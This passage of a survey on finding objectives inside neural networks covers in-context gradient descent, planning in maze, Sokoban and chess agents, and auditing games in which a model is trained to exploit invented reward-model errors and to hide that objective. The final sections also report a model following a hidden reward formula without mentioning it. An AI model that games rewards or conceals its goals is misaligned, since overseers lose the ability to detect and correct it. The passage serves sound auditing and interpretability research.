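Adding this to the first prediction, $\Phi_0 s_t$, gives exactly the prediction after one gradient step.

With the sequence 1, 2, 4, a starting guess of 0 for the multiplier and a step size of 0.2, the two vectors are [0, 2, 1] and [0, 4, 2], and the head is working at the second. Its scores are $4 \times 1 = 4$ and $4 \times 2 = 8$, and the values it copies are $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ and $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$. The update is therefore $0.2 \times (2 \cdot 1 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 2 \cdot 4) = 8$, and the layer predicts 8. Ordinary gradient descent also predicts 8, but it computes the multiplier as a separate number, which the head never does. The gradient at 0 is $-(2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = -10$, so one step moves the multiplier from 0 to 2, and $2 \times 4 = 8$.

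Anyone who found these matrices in a network and knew what the three parts of each vector stood for could work out what the head was minimising. $W_{OV}$ computes errors, $W_{QK}$ weights them, and together they form the gradient of one particular objective.

### Division by repeated correction

A fixed step size suits some sequences better than others. For 1, 3, 9, the same matrices predict 54 instead of 27 because a step of 0.2 is too large. The best multiplier for a sequence of single numbers is the sum of the products of neighbours divided by the sum of the squares of every number except the last. For 1, 2, 4 that is $(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4)/(1^2 + 2^2) = 10/5 = 2$, and for 1, 3, 9 it is $30/10 = 3$. The head computes only the numerator and multiplies it by the fixed step size instead of dividing. This works for 1, 2, 4 because the denominator is 5 and the step size is 1/5.

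Proposition 2 shows how a stack of linear attention layers can approximate the division, which for lists of numbers means inverting a matrix. The earlier layers gradually rescale the current item, and a final layer then takes one gradient step. In the example, the earlier layers need to turn 4 into 4/5, the solution of $5x = 4$. Starting from $x = 0$ and adding a tenth of the remaining error each time gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on, approaching 0.8. The last layer multiplies this by 10 to give 8. For 1, 3, 9 the same procedure gives $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. With enough layers, the network finds the multiplier that minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on large multipliers.

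*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs a transformer with linear attention that instead calculates the least-squares answer to a simple regression problem from the exact formula. Because linear attention allows more than one algorithm, von Oswald and colleagues had to examine their trained networks to find out which one the networks ran.

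They also designed a new kind of attention layer, the *mesa-layer*, which solves the whole problem at every position:

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \le t} \lVert v_j - \Phi k_j \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert \Phi \rVert^2$$

The keys $k_j$ are the inputs, the values $v_j$ are the targets, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The layer then applies $\hat\Phi_t$ to the query. If ordinary transformers approximate this solution over many layers, a network with a mesa-layer should do at least as well with fewer layers.

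Unlike the optimisers in the trained transformers, this one is part of the architecture. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to a billion weights that use a faster version of the layer. These models reached lower perplexity than several other recurrent designs, but were still worse than ordinary transformers at recalling details from the text. The formula shows that every such layer minimises a squared error, even before training. But trained matrices produce the keys and values, so the formula does not specify what the layer learns to predict, or from which inputs.

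### Comparing trained networks with the construction

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems. Each input contained ten examples of a random linear function, and the layer had to predict the function's value at a new point. Its predictions matched those of the hand-built layer almost perfectly. Since different algorithms can produce the same predictions, the team also corrected for a difference in scale between the two layers' weights and averaged them. The averaged layer performed as well as either original. Both original layers also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, because the step size was then too large. This is strong evidence that they use the same method, since a layer that had learned a more robust one would not have made the same errors.

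*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) later proved that a single linear attention layer can do no better than one gradient step on such problems. For a network this simple, someone could have deduced the learned algorithm from the architecture and training task, assuming training finds the best available solution.

In the 2023 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks to predict the next item in sequences of 50 items, each a list of ten numbers. They generated every sequence with a new random matrix. When they plotted the products of a one-layer network's trained matrices, the pattern of Proposition 1 was visible. After they fitted the step size and the starting guess, the construction reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly.

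Networks with six linear attention layers were harder to understand. The two matrix products in each head contain 3,200 numbers, but they were so regular that the team could describe them with 16. Averaging the compressed and trained versions barely changed the loss. Yet the team called the compressed description "convoluted" and couldn't match it exactly to Proposition 2, so they had an accurate summary of the weights but no explanation of what the weights did.

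They therefore used probes. If the layers improve a prediction step by step, a probe should read the next item more accurately from later layers. If the layers also rescale the current item as Proposition 2 requires, a probe should recover the rescaled item more accurately from later layers too. Both probes improved with depth and with the length of the sequence. The network's error closely matched that of the Proposition 2 algorithm run for as many steps as the network had layers. This match is more convincing because the team chose the algorithm's settings to predict as well as possible, not to match the network.

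In an appendix, the team tested the opposite case by giving every sequence the same matrix, which a network could simply memorise. One linear layer now did far better than a gradient step, its weights looked less structured, and the probes found only weak signs of the rescaling. The architecture and the loss formula were unchanged, but the optimiser was absent because the data no longer made it useful. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) report a similar dependence on data in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. As they made the training tasks more diverse, their transformers switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in training to one that worked for all linear functions.

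### The same process with softmax

Ordinary transformers have softmax attention and feed-forward layers, and their input vectors don't already combine each item with the previous one. Von Oswald and colleagues trained seven-layer transformers of this kind and found that the first layer learned to combine the items. A probe could recover item 49 almost perfectly from that layer's output at position 50, but not items from much earlier in the sequence. The first half of an induction head does the same kind of copying.

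The amount of copying depended on the task. In one version, the network saw only 5 numbers at each step from a process with 15 hidden ones. A calculation shows that exact prediction then requires at least three consecutive observations. In these networks, the probe could recover the four items before the current one.

Later layers behaved almost as if they had no softmax. The team replaced one layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When each item was a long enough list of numbers, the network did about as well after replacing any layer except the first. This counts against the idea that the network works like a full induction head, because that method needs a sharply peaked softmax. At every sequence length, networks with three and seven layers had almost the same error as three and seven steps of the Proposition 2 algorithm, respectively. The best network had only two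 layers, an ordinary one that could do the copying and a mesa-layer that could do the fitting.

This evidence is less direct than the evidence for the one-layer network. The team compared errors and probed activations, but did not derive the whole algorithm from the weights. A probe can also find information that the network does not use.

### Whether large language models learn this way

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The 2022 paper proposed that gradient descent inside the network explains this ability, although its experiments used only small networks. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises the paper's abstract because someone skimming it could easily expect an explanation of how GPT models learn from prompts.

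Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some setting of a transformer's weights carries out gradient descent on examples in the input from the claim that pre-training on ordinary text produces such weights. The constructions prove the first claim but are no evidence for the second. At the time, the main experiments had trained networks directly on the same kind of regression problem used to test them. The other 2023 paper partly answers this objection because its networks were trained on next-item prediction, but the training sequences still came from simple mathematical rules.

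Shen and colleagues also compared the hand-built query and key matrices with those in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. At that model's size, the hand-built matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real ones have far fewer numbers close to zero. This is weak evidence, because the hand-built head would also contain few zeros if the network stored its information along different directions in the residual stream. Their experiment on the order of examples is stronger evidence. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the examples' contributions, so the order makes no difference. LLaMA-7B's predictions changed considerably when the same eight examples appeared in a different order. They changed more than when the team fine-tuned the model with variants of gradient descent that do depend on order.

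The team then compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. On a dataset of news articles, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to the model's accuracy with a few examples in its prompt. The two methods also favoured different tokens. One explanation is that examples in the prompt mostly help the model recognise a task it already knows. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas the process in von Oswald and colleagues' networks adjusts a small model that exists only in the activations. For a closer comparison, the team tried fine-tuning only the value matrices of a single layer, but they could not test every part of the network that might contain such a model. They concluded that the question was still open.

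Even on regression problems, softmax transformers only approximate gradient descent. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 64 layers on problems that have an exact solution. The error stopped falling at about $10^{-8}$, almost a million times higher than the error gradient descent eventually reaches, and going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference. When they made the target values ten times larger, a 12-layer network's error grew by a factor of $10^8$, while gradient descent remained accurate. They traced part of the problem to multiplication, which softmax attention does imprecisely. With a special training method, they did get linear attention to learn single gradient steps to nearly the full precision of the computer's arithmetic.

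*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds that transformers fail abruptly on inputs unlike their training data, in cases where least squares gets gradually worse or stays exact. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, reject the least-squares account altogether. These results show that "the network runs gradient descent" can describe a softmax transformer well on familiar inputs but poorly on others. They do not contradict the finding for a single linear layer, where the trained network failed when gradient descent did.

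Other researchers have extended the gradient-descent account to more tasks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax attention may learn to classify examples by a form of gradient descent, and *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) makes a related case for another kind of classification. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about transformer layers in general. A prompt affects a layer's output exactly as a particular small change to the feed-forward weights would with no prompt, and each additional token changes these equivalent weights by an update that has the form of a gradient step.

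That result is less informative about objectives than it may seem, as Dherin and colleagues make clear. Any series of additions to a matrix can count as gradient descent on some loss, because one can always define a loss whose gradient equals the next addition. The result holds for every prompt and even for a network with random weights. Such a loss always exists, just as there is always an objective that a bottle cap perfectly maximises, so its existence reveals nothing about a particular network. Von Oswald and colleagues' finding is informative because they specified the objective in advance and their control networks did not optimise it.

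*Context Collapse* (2026) still lists two main explanations of how transformers learn from their prompts. One is gradient descent, and the other is Bayesian inference, in which the model works out which of many possible tasks best fits the examples. Both explanations can be true, because in the 2023 experiments the least-squares solution that the networks approximate is also the most probable rule, given the sequence and suitable prior assumptions.

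### How the researchers found the objective, and what it is about

Von Oswald and colleagues needed both to reason about training and to look inside the networks. They had written the program that generated the sequences, so they knew that least squares was the best way to predict them and could look for signs of it in the networks. Without that hypothesis, nobody would have thought to probe for the current item multiplied by the inverse of a matrix built from all the earlier ones, and the 16-number summary alone had not suggested it. But they had to examine the networks to find out whether they had learned this solution or a cruder one that would also have reduced the loss, such as repeating what followed the most similar item. Researchers who study a language model start without such a precise hypothesis, because nobody has a comparable formula for the best way to predict text from the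 internet.

The objective they found is also very limited. It ranks possible values of $\Phi$ by how well they fit the items already in the input, and the network starts afresh with each sequence. The network doesn't choose actions, and nothing in the objective favours one future over another. If a sequence suddenly became chaotic, the objective would still favour only the values of $\Phi$ that best fit the data, not preventing the chaos. A network with this objective meets a broad definition of a mesa-optimiser, but the objective is not an aim about the world, and finding it does not show that next-token prediction gives networks such aims.

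Even so, the objective could lead to the wrong result on a new task. The team gave their trained networks regression examples in the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, where each $y$ depends on the $x$ before it but each new $x$ is random. The networks' first layer still paired every item with the one before, so the networks also fitted a prediction of $x_2$ from $y_1$. With $n$ examples, that adds $n - 1$ meaningless pairs to the $n$ real ones. The networks' error rose briefly before it fell, and ordinary least squares on the same pairs showed the same rise. Training a separator token to go between examples greatly reduced the error. An investigator who knew only that these networks minimise squared error would not have foreseen the problem, because it came from the first layer's copying step, which determines the pairs the objective applies to.

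## Finding the target inside small networks that plan

Networks that play games act to bring about outcomes, such as reaching a piece of cheese or winning, unlike the sequence predictors that von Oswald and colleagues studied. Several teams have looked inside these networks for what produces this behaviour. What they find could be a goal, a plan for reaching it, or a fact that the plan depends on, such as where the cheese is. Editing any of these can send a network somewhere else, so a new destination does not prove that the edit changed its goal. How its behaviour changes is more informative. If the edit changed a fact, the network should act as if the world were different. If it changed the plan, the network should reach the same outcome by another route. If it changed the goal, the network should pursue a different outcome while still representing the world correctly.

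### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied another agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a network with 3.5 million weights that guides a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple formula based on three distances correctly predicted whether it would in 82.4% of cases. One of the distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent whose choice depends only on walking distance. The team concluded that the network pursues several goals and that features of the maze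 influence which one prevails, such as how close the cheese is.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each 16 by 16, whose positions correspond roughly to places in the maze. The team picked out by eye 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

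The team could also redirect the mouse by hand. They set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability of each move $a_i$ on the direct path to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean over the $t$ moves:

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

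Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the right move from square $s_i$. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares without cheese, the average was 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-move path without a wrong move only about 2.6% of the time ($0.695^{10}$), although it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network the team had not found must also track the cheese.

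These edits change where the channels represent the cheese as being, and the mouse goes there as it would if the cheese were really there. A mouse that had learned to avoid cheese would also need to know its location and might have very similar channels. This mouse seeks cheese because of how later layers use the location, which the experiments did not explain.

Mini and colleagues also tried to weaken the mouse's interest in cheese. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it was running. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. But in most of the mazes they inspected, it behaved just as if the cheese had been removed, and adding the difference did not draw it more strongly to the cheese, so the subtraction may have stopped the network from registering the cheese rather than changed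 its goal. A similar vector for the top-right corner may be closer to a goal, since adding it drew the mouse further into the corner. However, subtracting it did not have the opposite effect, and the vector came from comparing mazes with different layouts, so it may also have carried information about where the paths led.

### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. A box pushed into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in game simulator or planning procedure. Its network does three rounds of computation before each move.

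The team trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board alone. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and changed when one turned out to be blocked. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

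To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added vectors from untrained probes, and the results varied widely between probes.

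| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, untrained probe | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A trial counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so in every successful trial the boxes ended up on the targets and the edit changed only how they got there. This is strong causal evidence that the agent has a plan, but the trials did not test its goal.

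*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of such an algorithm to the weights of a Sokoban network. The network stores future moves in particular channels, and the weights between these channels encode how each move changes a position. These weights extend a path one step at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. An obstacle produces negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another path can take over. In this account, the nearest thing to a goal is the way the network starts paths at target squares. An investigator looking for a separate component that represents "all boxes on targets" might never find one, even though the agent works towards that outcome.

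### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines the network with a search program that tries out moves, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so attention moves information between squares.

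In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who did not foresee the rook move would have little reason to give up the knight. The team collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of the network does not, because these are the most likely to require looking ahead. Using *activation patching*, they altered each position slightly so that a different move became best, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run.

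At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

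One attention head in layer 12 carries much of this information back to the present decision. In the example, it copies information about the rook's future move from h4 to g6, where the knight is about to land. When the team set just the attention weight for this connection to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Other heads attend along the lines on which a knight, bishop or rook can move. The team took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked them from reading the square where it would land, so that the network could not compute what the piece would do there. This lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions.

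The form of the query-key comparison also suggested how to build a probe. Given the activations $h$, the probe scores each square $y$ as the possible destination of the third move by comparing it with $t_1$, the destination of the first:

$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^\top\, U^\top V\, h_{t_1}$$

The trained matrices $U$ and $V$ have the same roles as $W_q$ and $W_k$ in an attention head. The probe found the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

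Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play and did not work out the exact algorithm. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Cruz also found evidence that Leela considers alternatives, since disrupting the squares involved in one winning line often led it to choose another. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head was very important.

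### When the network plans one move and plays another

Leela does not always play the move its look-ahead favours. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations of intermediate layers straight to the output stage to see which move each layer would have chosen. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which some intermediate layer chose the right move but the full network chose another. In 63.4% of them, the right move was still the top choice after the last attention layer, so the final feed-forward layer must have changed the choice.

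The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. Patching, the layer-12 head and the probe all gave results much like those of Jenner and colleagues, with somewhat smaller effects. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer favoured moves that made Leela's own position safer, and found that this preference grew through the late layers. They then steered the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although Leela failed some it had solved before.

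The training objective doesn't explain the caution. Leela learns to predict which moves its search program will spend most time on, and in these puzzles the search spent 93.1% of its effort on the correct move. The network didn't misjudge the outcome either. Its second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's chosen move in 97.0% of the puzzles. Someone who had found the look-ahead and read that estimate would have confidently, but wrongly, predicted that Leela would play the correct move.

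Steering against caution comes closer to changing a goal than the edits to the maze or Sokoban agents do, because the board and the plan stay the same while the network's preference between moves changes. But caution may be just a habit that usually helps Leela win. Sandmann and colleagues measured it with concepts that programmers had written for a different chess engine, and have not worked out how Leela implements it.

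### Reading a reward model

In a game-playing agent, researchers have to find the standard the network uses to evaluate outcomes, if it has one. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) examines networks that do nothing but evaluate outcomes, by predicting the reward from two successive frames of the game CoinRun. Two of them reached mean squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on new data from the same game, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

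Filan took 16 examples in which the player reaches the coin, for which both networks correctly predicted a reward of about 10. Filan then edited the images so that the coin was above the player, who jumped up to it, and the average predictions fell to 0.15 and 0.3. For images of random pixels, one network predicted an average reward of 7 to 10 and the other 40 to 70, although no event in the game is worth more than 10. The network with the lower test error made the larger mistake. An agent that chose its actions by these predictions might prefer looking at noise to collecting coins.

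Standard interpretability methods did not explain the predictions. When Filan adjusted images to maximise the predicted reward, they became blurs of coloured shapes with predictions as high as 1,200. Probes for the distance between player and coin only halved the error of a constant guess, even when both were visible. The networks may still use distance, because probes did about equally well on networks that Filan had trained on a simpler task in which distances determine the answer. The methods led to the test with random pixels, which helped to show that the networks had learned the wrong standard, but they did not reveal what standard the networks had learned. This is discouraging for someone who hopes to read an agent's goal from its internals, because the methods fell short even though the location of the standard was known from the start.

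### Searching for objectives in general

Some alignment researchers have tried a top-down approach, asking what properties any objective must have and then searching a network for something that has them. They define an objective as the criterion by which a network selects actions that lead to its target. On this definition, an objective must contain information about the target, and whatever selects the actions must use that information.

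The researchers tested the idea on maze agents. They predicted that probes would read the cheese's position from the middle and later layers more easily in a cheese-seeking agent than in an agent trained to go to the corner or in an untrained network, and that the position of an irrelevant red gem would be harder to read. Both predictions held. But an agent that avoided cheese could have produced the same scores, and the test could not identify the corner-seeking agent's target because every network represented the corner. Above all, nobody knew which part of the network selected the actions, so the researchers could not distinguish an objective from other facts the network uses to act.

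Another approach looks for the objective in the changes that training makes to the weights. Suppose a network first trains on reward A until it is competent, which gives weights $w_A$, and then trains on a different reward B in the same environment, which gives $w_B$. If it already understands the environment, the second round might mostly change what it pursues. Subtracting that change from the first network should then produce one that avoids whatever B rewards:

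$$w' = w_A - (w_B - w_A) = 2w_A - w_B$$

A researcher tried this, then briefly retrained the network to repair the damage to its skills. The network showed no visible tendency to avoid B's reward. The second round had probably also changed its skills and its knowledge of the environment, and reversing a change in the weights doesn't necessarily reverse its effect on behaviour. Averaging the changes from many different rewards might cancel out some of this interference. But a small network might have no separate objective to isolate, only habits that each work in particular circumstances.

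If researchers could reliably find a network's objective, they might be able to replace it. The hope, known as *retargeting the search*, is that a capable network will have general planning machinery that takes its target from one place, so developers could write in their own target without retraining the rest. The maze agent gives this some support, since changing one activation was often enough to redirect it. But the edit changed only the agent's representation of where the cheese was, so developers could use it to send the agent to a chosen square but not to give it a goal other than cheese. The agent also had several overlapping parts that tracked the cheese, and its tendency to head for the corner competed with the edit.

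### A language model's map

Language models can also navigate mazes, with the goal given in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move one step at a time through text grids to a marked square. The model made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. These results alone cannot show whether an agent is pursuing the goal badly or not pursuing it at all, so the team also looked for the model's internal representation of the grid.

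Arghal and colleagues trained a small network as a probe to read the contents of each grid cell from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe identified up to 76% of cells correctly, and its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off. The team then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on it. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The team takes this as a sign that many failures come from a mistaken map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

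That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The real grid accounts for about 87% of the model's moves, which is more than the decoded map does. In an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some mistakes would match a wrong map by chance. The team's preliminary causal tests were also mostly negative. They copied in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved, but this changed the model's choices only when they did it in all layers at once, and only at certain tokens. So they have not established that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

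The activations also contained traces of a plan. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

The model's behaviour gave the clearest sign of an aim that the prompt had not assigned. In some grids, the team placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their map probes had no category for keys, so even perfectly accurate probes would not have revealed the model's attraction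 to them.

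## Audits of language models given a hidden objective

Investigators of a large model often do not know what to look for, just as the designers of the maze probes had not thought of keys. If they find something that resembles a goal, they have no correct answer to check it against. In an *auditing game*, some researchers train a secret objective into a model and others try to discover it. The first group knows the correct answer, so it can measure how much the investigators gain from access to the model's internals and how much from access to its training data.

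### Planting the objective

Most of this research builds on Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The team started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which, like other chatbots, had learned partly from the scores of a reward model. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for dishes like omelettes.

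The team trained Haiku on documents that described these errors as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors that the team introduced only at test time. The behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so 47 separate habits would not explain why the model exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. The team concluded that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and called this objective *reward-model sycophancy*. Like the CoinRun test with the moved coin, this reasoning depends on cases where two explanations predict different behaviour. The team could therefore establish the answer to the game from the model's training and observed behaviour, without looking inside it.

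At first the model readily disclosed its objective of getting high scores. The team trained it to stop, in part by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures.

### What the four teams found

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. They had different levels of access to the model, and all but one could study a representative sample of its training data. After some open-ended investigation, each team received one example of the strange behaviour. The team had to explain what caused it and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

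Auditors found many oddities just by talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, replied vaguely that it added depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors forced its answer to begin with the opening of a "hidden scratchpad", it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

Three teams gave the correct explanation and identified the 52 errors. They succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the list or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject. The fourth team, which did not have the training data, failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and the teams also had different access to the model. But all three successful teams relied on the data, so the game did not show that anyone could find the objective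 from the model alone.

### How sparse autoencoders helped

In the fastest team, one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes by using a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that Kamath and colleagues used to explain attention scores. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes a strength $f_k$ for each direction $d_k$ in its dictionary of features and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \max(0,\, W x + b), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

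Training adjusts the matrix $W$, the directions and the offsets $b$ and $c$ to minimise the average, over many activations, of

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the use of many directions at once. Developers usually keep each direction at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce this second penalty just by combining tiny strengths with very long directions. After training, researchers work out what each feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

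The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features they activated. One feature was most active on training documents about errors in reward models. This astonished the team at first, because the tool seemed to have extracted something the model was concealing. They later found that semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, worked equally well with the same sentence. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the team could have found the documents without access to the model's internals.

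The sparse autoencoder did better when the team started from a symptom. A search for documents similar to the omelette recipe returns only more recipes, but the autoencoder showed that features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking while the model wrote the recipe. The team switched the error features on and off and found that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. The training data could show that the model had read about such errors, but only this experiment showed that the information was affecting the recipe.

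### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same game to AI agents. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the team ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may slightly overstate the agents' ability, because the team had also used this game to develop them. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

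Features and semantic search were the most important tools. The agents could win with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text did not include the invented documents. The training formula suggests why. If a concept occurs in a fraction $p$ of the training text, a direction for it can reduce the average error only in proportion to $p$, so representing a concept that never occurs does not reduce the error at all. An auditor who relies on such features might therefore need to have the incriminating text already, which might not be possible in a real audit.

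### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. Their tool consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, both networks train to minimise

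$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with more reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the two networks reduce it to 0.3, the score is 0.7. The networks in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

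This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising. The team now first trains both networks on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 describes what a language model might be attending to in a passage. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from normal language. To check whether the explanations contained a private code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

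Researchers can also edit an explanation to test whether the activation it describes affects behaviour. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at a single token. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random vector had less effect. This is causal evidence that the model's response depended on a representation of the reward. It is limited evidence about whether the model has a stable goal, however, because the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt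 and did not appear in the public version of the model.

### An audit without the training data

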